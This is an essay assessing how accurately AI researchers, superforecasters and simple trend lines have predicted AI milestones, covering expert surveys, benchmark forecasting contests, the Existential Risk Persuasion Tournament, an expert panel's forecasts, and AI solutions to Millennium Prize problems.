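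Robots did much better at running. The milestone, also due in mid-2026, is for a two-legged robot to beat the fastest people over 5 km through city streets. In April 2026 a robot from the Chinese company Honor ran the Beijing half-marathon in 50 minutes 26 seconds, steering itself, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026). The human record is 57:20. The robot averaged just under 12 minutes per 5 km, faster than anyone has run that distance. A year earlier, only six of the 21 robots that started had finished (Mukherjee, 2026, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*). Roboticists were not very impressed by such records. They consider sprinting the easy part of the problem, according to Popa's *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (2026).

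**Games.** AI reached the poker milestone on time. Respondents gave it an even chance of happening by 2019, and in July of that year Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat top players at Texas hold 'em. Agent57 came six years early, if it counts as meeting the Atari milestone. The forecast dates for Angry Birds and StarCraft were 2020 and 2021, but Alexander still listed both as unachieved in June 2023. He also listed as unachieved a milestone forecast for 2026, which was to play a randomly chosen, unfamiliar computer game as well as a human novice within ten minutes. His verdicts are more than three years old, and general-purpose models have improved enormously since, so they may be out of date, particularly the third.

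**Language, code and music.** Respondents gave an even chance that AI would write simple, readable Python programs by 2026, and Alexander dates the achievement to 2021. Their date for the school essay was 2023, the year in which he counts it as achieved. AI is close to the hit song milestone, which requires a song good enough for the top 40. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot 100 Hit* (2026) covers a song by a Los Angeles rapper that entered the main US singles chart this summer. An executive at Treblo appears to have confirmed that AI generated it, although the rapper denies this, as Qué!'s *Un rapero de Shoreline Mafia llega al Billboard con una canción* (2026) reports. Even if AI did generate the song, a place in the Hot 100 could be below the top 40.

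The researchers made their largest errors in mathematics. They gave AI an even chance of matching the best Putnam entrants by 2051. *hurtling through 2026*, a check of one forecaster's predictions for the year, reports that several AI systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026. This is indirect evidence, because the olympiad is for school pupils and the Putnam is for undergraduates. Still, a system that solves every olympiad problem is very unlikely to need another 25 years to match the best Putnam entrants. The theorem milestone, dated 2066, requires a system to prove theorems worthy of top journals "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with the theorems itself. AI systems now prove new results of that standard. It is less clear whether they also choose the questions routinely and without help, but 2066 looks decades too late either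 way.

| Subfield | Milestone | Even chance by | Status | Compared with forecast | Source for status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robotics | Fold laundry like a shop employee | End of 2021 | Towels at 68% of a worker's output | Late | DeGeurin |
| Robotics | Assemble any LEGO set | 2026 | Low scores even on short builds in simulation | Late | *JARVIS* |
| Robotics | Win a 5 km race | 2026 | Half-marathon faster than the human record | On time | Xinhua |
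| Games | Win at poker | 2019 | Achieved in 2019 | On time | Zhang and colleagues |
| Games | Beat the best at Angry Birds | 2020 | Not achieved by June 2023 | Late | Alexander |
| Games | Beat the best at StarCraft | 2021 | Not achieved by June 2023 | Late | Alexander |
| Games | Outperform testers on all Atari games | 2026 | Achieved in 2020, though Levermore disagrees | Early | Zhang and colleagues |
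| Games | Learn an unfamiliar game in ten minutes | 2026 | Not achieved by June 2023 | Unclear | Alexander |
| Coding | Write simple Python programs | 2026 | Achieved in 2021 | Early | Alexander |
| Language | Write a high-grade school essay | 2023 | Achieved in 2023 | On time | Alexander |
| Music | Compose a US top 40 song | 2026 | One apparent Hot 100 entry | Close | Stereogum |
| Mathematics | Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | Perfect olympiad scores in 2026 | Decades early | *hurtling through 2026* |
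| Mathematics | Prove publishable theorems | 2066 | Not achieved by June 2023; new research-level proofs since | Decades early | Alexander, for 2023 |

The order in which researchers expected subfields to progress looks less accurate now than it did in 2023. Of the 32 milestones, they expected laundry to come eighth and the two in mathematics to come last, but AI reached the mathematics milestones before laundry.

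### Did the subfields differ, or only the questions?

One reason to doubt the pattern is that a task can be feasible before anyone has done it. A task that nobody with money and talent has attempted will look late on any public record, even if a good team could have finished it in a few months. Levermore acknowledged that his count was probably too low for this reason. Zhang and colleagues changed the wording when they surveyed researchers in 2019, asking when each milestone would be achieved and made public.

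The 5 km race shows how much the apparent timing of a milestone can depend on effort. If Honor needed no more than a year of work to win in April 2026, then the milestone was feasible by April 2025 under the survey's definition. But most of the robots in that month's Beijing race couldn't finish, so anyone grading the forecasts then would have marked robot running as far behind schedule.

Angry Birds may be a similar case. It has an annual competition, mostly among academics, but has never had the investment that Go or poker had. Respondents in 2016 expected this milestone sooner than any other except poker, and perhaps they were right that a leading laboratory could have reached it by 2020. StarCraft is different because DeepMind did try. Its AlphaStar system reached the game's highest league in 2019 but did not consistently beat the best professionals.

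Laundry folding remains hard to automate despite years of work. 凤凰网科技's *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (2026), another Chinese-language report, recounts that the maker of Laundroid, a $16,000 folding machine, filed for bankruptcy in 2019, and that a rival called FoldiMate appeared at trade shows for years without ever reaching customers. The companies now working on the problem have raised billions of dollars between them, but as of August 2026 some of their robots still took several minutes to fold one garment and could fail on an unfamiliar type of clothing. Folding is difficult because cloth changes shape whenever the robot touches it.

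A second doubt is that the organisers set different standards for different subfields. Most of the game milestones require beating the best players in the world, whereas several of the language ones require only "good answers" or an explanation that satisfies a layman. This difference would make language look early and games late even if both subfields had moved at the same speed. But it can't explain the most extreme cases. The Putnam milestone is decades early even though it requires matching the best young mathematicians, while the laundry milestone, which requires only the skill of an average shop employee, is five years late.

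There is good evidence that progress in mathematics came much earlier than researchers expected, and that progress in handling objects came later. The evidence that progress came early in language and code is fairly good, though most of the milestones reached early were modest. The evidence that progress came late in games is weak, because two of the five game milestones in the table were reached on time or early, the verdicts on the other three date from 2023, and at least one of those verdicts may reflect a lack of interest.

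Changes in funding may also explain some of this. In 2016 games were the most prominent area of AI research. AlphaGo had won only weeks before the survey opened, and researchers gave very early dates for several games. Over the following years the leading laboratories shifted most of their effort to language models. Estimating when a task will become feasible partly requires predicting what researchers will be working on by then, and few people in 2016 would have predicted a focus on text prediction.

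### How the 2022 round fared

By 2019, three years before ChatGPT, researchers had already begun to revise their dates in the right direction. Zhang and colleagues repeated 18 of the milestones with the stricter wording, which should have pushed dates later, but respondents gave earlier dates for 13 of them. The predicted date moved 29 years closer for the Putnam, 25 for the bestseller and 12 for theorem-proving.

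The 2022 round of the main survey went badly on tasks that were about to fall. Alexander counted nine milestones that had happened by mid-2023, and in all nine cases the 2022 respondents had named a later date. In eight of the nine, they had given less than a 10% chance of its happening so soon. (His table for 2022 marks two further milestones, speech transcription and filming from a new angle, as not yet achieved, although his table for 2016 lists both as achieved. Counting them would make it eleven out of eleven.)

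Some of the nine had happened before the survey began. Pluribus had won at poker in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected a machine good enough for the World Series of Poker in 2027. Systems had learned to group unfamiliar images and write simple Python by 2021, and respondents expected both in 2025. Alexander considered the innocent explanation that people may assume a survey wouldn't ask about something already done, and conclude that the task must be harder than it sounds.

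ChatGPT came out a few months after the survey closed, and Alexander reports that judges credited it with five milestones that no AI had reached when respondents answered. The median forecasts for these milestones were four, five, five, nine and ten years, while the correct answer was a few months.

Respondents also predicted the order of the tasks poorly. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon they expected AI to achieve tasks and how soon it did. Squaring the correlation shows that the two rankings share between 1% and 4% of their variation. The task respondents expected AI to achieve soonest was again Angry Birds.

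He suspects that respondents picked a number of years that sounded reasonable instead of working out a date. Someone who thinks a problem is moderately hard may say "six years" in 2016 and "six years" again in 2022. If the solution arrives in 2022 or 2023, the first answer looks accurate and the second far too late, although the person reasoned the same way both times. Predicted dates would have slipped by six years between the two rounds if everyone did this, and not at all if nobody did and nothing surprising happened. The median slip was three years. That fits the large number of ten-year answers in 2016 and suggests that the good overall score in Levermore's check was partly luck.

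The 2022 respondents forecast the most distant milestones much better than their predecessors. They moved the forecast for the Putnam from 2051 to 2027, which now looks about right, and for theorem-proving from 2066 to 2037, which still looks too late. But they moved the forecast for the 5 km race later, from 2026 to 2032, and Honor's robot ran its half-marathon less than four years after they answered.

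## Do AI experts forecast better than generalists and simple trend lines?

The researchers who answered the 2022 survey missed several milestones that were only months away. We can't tell from the survey whether other people would have done better, because only AI researchers took part. Forecasting contests on benchmark scores are more useful for this comparison, because experts and generalists can forecast the same score for the same date, and anyone can calculate what a simple trend line would have predicted.

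### Steinhardt's benchmark contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, and his research group set up a forecasting contest. They recruited people through Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy, and offered $5,000 in prizes for each of four benchmarks. The forecasters estimated the best score any AI system would reach on each benchmark by the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

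MATH consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, and the system has to produce the answer itself. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in subjects from school to professional level. Of the other two benchmarks, one tests whether a system can recognise pictures subtly altered to fool it, and the other tests whether it can recognise actions in short videos. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results.

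| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 68% |
| Altered pictures (adversarial CIFAR-10) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower than forecast |
| Actions in videos (Something Something v2) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher than forecast |

The size of the MATH error depended on the timing of one result. Google published the record score, by a model called Minerva, on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts fell due. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited until July, the forecast would have been about six points too high instead of 38 points too low. Even so, the forecasters underestimated the pace of progress, since they had expected a score of just over 50% in 2025 and it came three years early.

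Hypermind's software may also have made their forecasts worse, because it limited how wide a range they could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that this limit explained his miss on MMLU, but he was 90% sure he would have missed badly on MATH anyway. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI. They faced no such limit, and gave only about a one in four chance that the best MATH score would be above 50% by 2026.

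No AI researchers registered forecasts for the first contest, so it can't show whether they would have done better. Steinhardt suspects that the typical researcher would have done worse. In 2021 he publicly described the Hypermind forecast for 2025 as surprisingly high, and he thought he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. At least one person had told his group that MATH was a pointless benchmark because it was so far beyond what models could do. This evidence is weak, but it is consistent with researchers' poor performance in the 2022 survey.

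In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, and this time a researcher did well. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the best MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU fell at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did, while Hypermind's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU.

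On MATH, Steinhardt also beat both simple rules, with a median forecast only a little above the true score. The no-change forecast was 50.3%, 19 points too low. The record had risen by 43 points since August 2021, and a second rise of that size would have taken it to 94%, 24 points too high. A trend line is a poor guide when progress comes in jumps, because it depends so much on when someone draws it. For example, the line for MATH was almost flat the day before Minerva came out.

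The MMLU forecasts show what technical knowledge can add. Hypermind's median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%. Steinhardt objected at the time that a laboratory could get 74.2% just by combining the methods behind two existing models, Minerva and DeepMind's Chinchilla, which nobody had yet done. A generalist who looked only at past scores would have missed this.

His explanations were less accurate than his numbers. For MATH, he had listed several possible improvements and thought together they might plausibly add 14 points, but the score rose by 19. He had forgotten that newer models would train on more data as well as being larger, and he had expected only some of the listed improvements to happen, when most did.

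Steinhardt also tried to rank the participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 contest between superforecasters and experts. Their forecasts were for 2024, so he had no results yet and compared them with the Metaculus forecast from a year later. By that measure, the AI experts did better. In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters had been 95% confident that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%. They seem to have missed the news about Minerva, and Steinhardt acknowledged that the experts may have done better simply because they had heard it in time.

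### The tournament's results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved by mid-2025, so we can now check the forecasts directly instead of relying on a stand-in. Four of these questions were about AI scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a reading comprehension test on long texts) and about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

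| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave the actual outcome a higher probability than the superforecasters did in all four cases, on average two and a half times as high. They clearly forecast better, but still not well, since even on their best question they gave the actual result less than a 50% chance. The olympiad result surprised both groups, although the experts had considered it nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters had.

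Over all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

These results are compatible partly because four questions are a small share of 38. Suppose we treat each percentage in the table as the chance a group gave to a yes-or-no event that then happened. The superforecasters' average Brier score on the four questions is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58, so both are far worse than the 0.25 baseline. The difference between the groups is large, at about 0.24. Spread over 38 questions, though, it changes the overall average by only 0.025. (The institute used a more complicated score, because many of the questions asked for a number, but the dilution works in the same way.)

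Experts were also less accurate than superforecasters on two climate questions. Climate specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air that year was 0.60 million tonnes, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

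On these questions, specialists in both fields expected more progress than generalists did, which made the AI experts more accurate and the climate experts less accurate. The AI experts may have understood their field better, but the same results would appear if specialists were optimistic about whatever they work on and AI happened to be the field that sped up. A handful of questions from one period can't separate these explanations. Steinhardt's point about combining Minerva and Chinchilla is better evidence of understanding, because he gave the reason in advance.

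### Why simple rules did so well

Individual forecasters in the tournament, expert or not, did not beat either the no-change forecast or trend extrapolation. They weren't just guessing, though, because a sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the gap between the middle of the field and the bottom 3%.

The mix of questions again explains this result, because many were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. Carbon capture from the air was about as small in 2024 as in 2022, so a forecast of no change would have been almost exactly right and would have beaten both groups by a wide margin. The same rule fails on AI, where it would have predicted a MATH record of about 50% and no olympiad gold medal. The Forecasting Research Institute's comparison with simple rules covers all 38 questions together, so it doesn't show that a no-change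 forecast beats experts on AI progress. A trend line would be a stronger baseline for the AI questions.

Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. The medians also did slightly better than the no-change forecast, though the evidence for this is weak. They didn't beat trend extrapolation.

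Taking the median of several forecasts helps when their errors fall in opposite directions and cancel out. Suppose five people forecast a benchmark score at 35%, 50%, 58%, 70% and 85%, and the result is 60%. They miss by about 14 points on average, but the median forecast, 58%, misses by only two. If each forecast had been 30 points lower, the average miss would be about 30 points and the median would miss by 32. The median no longer helps because all five forecasts are too low.

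Forecasts of AI benchmarks in 2021 and 2022 looked more like the second case. Hypermind's 12.7% forecast for MATH combined many people's views and was still far too low. Policymakers who want a forecast should still ask many people and take the median, but this won't protect them if the whole group underestimates how fast AI will advance.

### The panel's first checkable forecasts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has asked larger groups about more recent systems. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, its members forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years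 earlier than the median expert had forecast.

This error is real, but the percentages make it look larger than it is. A reader commenting on the institute's article pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers and 14% means about two. When the panel answered the question, the top four models had solved one problem each and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 therefore added two problems to those AI systems had already solved.

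The scoring rule also favours high results. The platform replaces its problems over time, but the question resolves at the highest score on any set, so a harder later set can't lower the result. With 15 problems in a set and many models attempting them, some model will eventually score well by luck. A good forecaster should therefore predict a higher score than they expect from a typical model on a typical set. The rule probably explains only part of the miss, since more than doubling the expected score would take a lot of luck.

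The panel seemed at first to do better on the time horizon. In the survey that opened on 20 April 2026, members forecast the longest software task that any AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured in hours of skilled human work. METR, which measures time horizons, put the record at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

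On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's median forecast and only about 20 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months of the year left. Almost all of the rise that the experts had expected to take until December happened in under three weeks.

The experts' forecast is close to a simple trend line. A rise from 1.5 hours in late April to 3.4 hours at the end of December means doubling about every seven months, the same rate METR estimated when it introduced the measure in March 2025. The forecast was probably too low, because developers have released stronger models since May. The forecaster who wrote *hurtling through 2026* made a similar mistake with the 50% time horizon. A prediction from mid-January already seemed clearly too conservative by early March.

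The final answer will depend on METR's testing schedule as well as the models' abilities. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the organisation may take some time to measure a new model and may skip some releases. A model that could complete eight-hour tasks in December wouldn't count if METR hadn't tested it yet.

Superforecasters no longer seem to expect slower progress than experts on this measure. In the same survey, the median superforecaster gave an even chance that AI would handle eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the median expert said 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were more sceptical than experts on every AI benchmark. They may have learned from that tournament, in which case the experts' earlier advantage on AI came from what each group believed in 2022 and may not recur.

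Contests like these also leave out some of the best-informed experts. One participant in both Hypermind's contest and the 2022 tournament skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result for months before the public did. Murphy and colleagues say that several members of the panel also decline questions on which they have inside information. This is sensible in a fair contest, but it means the scores understate how much some people in the laboratories know about the next few months.

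### A Millennium Prize problem

The panel's most striking forecasting error may be in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven unsolved problems and offered $1 million for each. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, another of the problems by each of three dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the median estimates of the 277 experts who answered.

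In the Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps to run the panel, gave a much lower figure for 2027 and higher ones for the later dates. For comparison, the third column below uses a crude rule, which assumes that someone solves one of the problems every 25 years on average, as had happened since 2000. The chance of at least one solution in *t* years is then 1 − e^(−*t*/25).

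| By the end of | Median expert | One solution every 25 years | Mayland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 10% | 9% | 2% |
| 2030 | 20% | 19% | 40% |
| 2040 | 60% | 46% | 80% |

For 2027 and 2030, the median expert forecast is almost the same as that of the crude rule, which uses no information about AI. Some experts reasoned from the historical rate, but the close match is probably a coincidence, because the experts disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter of them gave 10% or less and another quarter gave at least 50%. The superforecasters' median was 20.5%, almost identical to the experts'.

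AI solved two of the problems within 15 months of the survey. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. The agents took 88 hours to find the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Another model needed 17 hours to write it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

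A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with the company's model Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean code. The journalist Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the steps the next day with several proof-checking programs.

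Under the panel's rules, the 2027 question resolves as "yes" only if there are credible reports from the Clay Institute that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. Help counts as substantial if most of a panel of five specialists agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that it "likely could not have been produced without the AI". Without such reports, the question resolves as "no".

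Mayland read this strictly. According to MathWorld, the Clay Institute will consider a solution for the prize only after it has appeared in a suitable publication, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. A solution would therefore have had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027, which is why Mayland gave only 2%. Finding such details is a large part of what superforecasters do well, and it takes no knowledge of AI. But the panel's rules require a report that someone has found a solution, and don't mention the award of a prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute's news pages (2026) already carry notices about both results, so the organisers could reasonably decide either way.

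The scores depend almost entirely on that decision, so they are weak evidence of how well these people understood AI. If the organisers accept a report from the Clay Institute without waiting for the prize process, the median expert's 10% gets a Brier score of 0.81 and Mayland's 2% gets 0.96, where 1 is the worst possible score. If they insist on the full process, the same forecasts score 0.01 and 0.0004, which are both nearly perfect.

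Under the strict reading, even 2030 isn't certain, because the two-year wait starts only with publication and Alpöge didn't publish a conventional paper with his proof. For the Poincaré conjecture, the Clay Institute took about seven years after the solution was published to announce that it had met the conditions.

The requirement for substantial help should be easy to meet for the Riemann hypothesis, since Alpöge's proof is probably longer than all the Lean code people have ever written. Navier–Stokes is more open to dispute because OpenAI's agents relied heavily on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together. Scientific American wrote that some mathematicians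 might say the proof succeeded only through a loophole. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, announced a stronger result on the same day as the Riemann proof.

The experts' understanding of AI should be judged by how likely they thought a solution was, leaving aside the prize rules. Most thought a solution was unlikely for years to come. Those who read the rules loosely typically gave it about a 10% chance by the end of 2027. Those who read them strictly typically gave a 20% chance for the 2030 question, which on their reading required a published solution by the end of 2028.

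Forecasters on Metaculus were somewhat less surprised. isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) asks only whether AI will be responsible for the next solution, which largely avoids the problem of dates. In November 2025 the crowd gave this a 38% chance. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) sets a stricter test, in which the AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters gave this a 26.5% chance of happening before 2030, and their median date was December 2035.

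The experts who gave high probabilities often cited a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Later press reports identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Sceptics on the panel ignored the claim or dismissed it as corporate talk. One of them quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to these problems.

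Hassabis was right about which problem would be solved and wrong about the date by only a couple of months, although a rival company solved it first. Mayland, who isn't a mathematician or an AI researcher by profession, had based his forecast for 2030 largely on how far he trusted Hassabis, which led him to a probability twice the experts' median.

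## Can specialists in one subfield judge progress in another?

AI researchers who forecast progress outside their own subfield rely mostly on what other people report, and have to decide how far to trust it. For example, a roboticist might estimate when AI will prove publishable theorems, or a language researcher when robots will fold laundry. Much of the survey evidence consists of forecasts like these, because the organisers assigned milestones at random.

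### Why specialists might judge other subfields badly

Researchers see both the successful and the failed experiments in their own subfield, but they learn about other subfields mainly through announcements, which report successes. They may therefore be too pessimistic about their own work and too impressed by work in other subfields.

Specialists may also expect every subfield to move at the speed they are used to. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra says AI will more likely than not be able to sustain itself without people within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives this less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median is 50 years. He has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, and concludes that "these things always take longer than you think they will". Those technologies may be the right comparison, since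 a self-sustaining AI would have to run power stations and factories. But a journalist who had spent the same years covering language models would probably have concluded that progress comes sooner than people expect.

Asking people in the other subfield is less helpful than one might hope, because researchers can misjudge what their own colleagues think. In the NLP Community Metasurvey, which Julian Michael, Ari Holtzman and colleagues ran in May and June 2022, natural language processing (NLP) researchers gave their views on disputed questions and guessed how their colleagues would answer. Only 17% agreed that scaled-up versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but respondents had guessed, on average, that 47% would. An outsider who relied on these guesses would have overestimated agreement nearly threefold. The higher figure might still have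 led the outsider to a better forecast, since ChatGPT came out five months later.

The most serious difficulty is that the decisive method may come from another subfield. The roboticist Benjie Holson describes such a case in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. In September 2025 he published 15 household challenges for robots, such as using a key and hanging up a shirt. He expected someone to complete the easiest within a month or two and the hardest within 12 to 18 months. The company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 in about three months.

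Holson had assumed that turning a key or spreading peanut butter required a sense of force, but the company's robot used only cameras. He had also doubted that language models were much use in robotics, because they could list the steps for making tea but couldn't help with the hard part, picking up the teapot. He changed his mind when roboticists began building on models already trained on text and images, which contain a good deal of information about teapots before any robot training. Holson misjudged his own subfield because the method that advanced it came from language research.

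Rodney Brooks, who has worked in AI and robotics for 50 years, predicted in 2018 that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 and that someone had already published the key paper. Both predictions were right. Language models became the big thing in 2023, and the paper behind them dates from 2017. But Brooks acknowledges in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) that he had no idea it would be language models. At the start of 2023 he still thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules. His long experience helped him judge how fast the field adopts new ideas, but not which idea would succeed.

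### Why a generalist might do well enough

One reply is that subfields are no longer very separate. A single large model can now write programs, prove theorems, translate and describe pictures, and improving it usually makes it better at all of these. Someone who follows these general models may therefore be able to forecast progress in many subfields without specializing in any. Holson's surprise also supports this argument. A generalist who had seen pretraining (training a model on a large, varied dataset before teaching it a specific task) transform language research would have had reason to expect the same in robotics.

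Benchmark scores partly support the reply. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one general measure of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the group's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, this works because the scores are highly correlated, so a model that does well on one test tends to do well on the others.

A high correlation between two subfields' scores is less useful for forecasting than it sounds, because it doesn't show how far each subfield has to go. Suppose scores on a mathematics test rise from 10% to 50% to 90% over three generations of models, while scores on a robotics test rise from 1% to 5% to 9%. The correlation is a perfect 1, even though AI is close to a full score in mathematics and far from one in robotics. Some of the correlation also arises because newer models have more computing power and better data, so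 they beat older ones at almost everything. Scores on any two tests that improve over the same years will therefore be correlated. To forecast when robots will fold laundry, one has to know how quickly laundry scores rise as AI improves in general, which a specialist might know.

There is more direct evidence that progress has carried over into robotics. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), an assessment for Epoch AI, reports that every leading company working on the hardest manipulation tasks starts from a pretrained model. It also cites a Toyota Research Institute comparison of one pretrained model with systems trained for single tasks, using 1,800 attempts with real robots and 47,000 in simulation. After further training on each task, the pretrained model did at least as well as the specialised systems on nearly all the tasks.

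Progress in language models still carries over only partly to robotics. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests what its models can do in risky or unfamiliar areas, had language models supervise a separate program that moves a robot arm based on camera images and an instruction. Early language models made the robot perform much worse. The best current ones make it only slightly worse on tasks the program can do alone, and they help on some tasks it can't. A generalist who followed only language models would have been right that they were becoming useful for robotics, but would have overestimated how much they already helped.

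### A small test from 2017

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, is one of the few people who have forecast progress in several subfields and published a full score of their forecasts. In January 2017 he gave probabilities for about a dozen developments, most of them due by the end of that year. The Atari forecasts use a scale on which random play scores 0% and a professional game tester scores 100%. Montezuma's Revenge is an unusually hard Atari game, and Labyrinth is a set of three-dimensional mazes and other tasks.

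| Forecast for 2017 | Main basis | Probability | Happened? | Squared gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best median Atari score of 300–500% | Trend line | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Best median Atari score of 400–500% | Trend line | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Best mean Atari score of 1,500–4,000% | Trend line | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Over 120% on Montezuma's Revenge | A few optimistic experts | 70% | No | 0.49 |
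| Speech recognition essentially solved | A few optimistic experts | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| "Really impressive" transfer learning | Popularity of the topic | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| Over 120% on Labyrinth | Recent results | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Matching a 2016 Atari system with 5% of the data | Recent results | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| Deep learning in a top-three StarCraft program | Early research results | 60% | No | 0.36 |
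| No human defeats AlphaGo | Recent results | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| No human-level AI | General knowledge | 95% | Yes | 0.00 |

Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, reported a Brier score of 0.22. However, the 12 terms in his formula include a secondary prediction about transfer learning that he says he left out. Without it, the score is 0.21. Seven of the remaining 11 forecasts came true. Someone who knew how many of the events would happen, but not which ones, could have given each a 64% chance and scored 0.23, so Brundage did only slightly better overall.

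Brundage's average scores differed widely by method. The three forecasts that extended a trend line average 0.12. The three that relied on optimistic experts or on a topic's popularity average 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 baseline. He attributed some of this to spending a lot of time with people who worried about AI's effects on society, some of whom worried because they expected very fast progress. He resolved to seek out more sceptics.

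He also noticed that he had done better in areas he knew, such as Atari, than in areas he didn't, such as speech recognition. The table only partly supports this. He got the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge wrong when he deferred to optimists. He also had no trend line for any unfamiliar area, so we can't tell whether his other Atari forecasts succeeded because he knew the subject or because he had good data to extend.

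Even the trend forecasts came true only with the help of extra computing power. The best median score, 434%, came from Ape-X, which used far more computing power than its predecessors. The best system with ordinary resources, Rainbow, reached 223%. Marc Bellemare, an Atari researcher whom Brundage consulted, thought that none of the three trend forecasts would have come true among systems with similar computing power. If we mark all three as wrong, Brundage's overall score becomes 0.30. He was predicting the combined effect of better methods and more computing power, and it is easy to mistake gains from computing power for gains from better methods.

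All four of his errors were overestimates, whereas forecasters in the 2021 and 2022 contests mostly underestimated progress. This is partly because of the form of the questions. A forecast that scores will pass 120%, with no upper limit, can only be wrong by being too optimistic.

### How language models changed reinforcement learning

Transfer learning means using what a system has learned on one task to help it with another. After his forecast failed, Brundage concluded that transfer learning was harder than he had realised. Two weeks later, Jeremy Howard and the expert Brundage had consulted about it, Sebastian Ruder, published a method for training a model on general text and then adapting it to particular language tasks. By the end of 2018, OpenAI's first GPT model and Google's BERT had made this approach famous. Brundage had been right that something impressive was close, but he had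 been thinking mainly about systems that play games.

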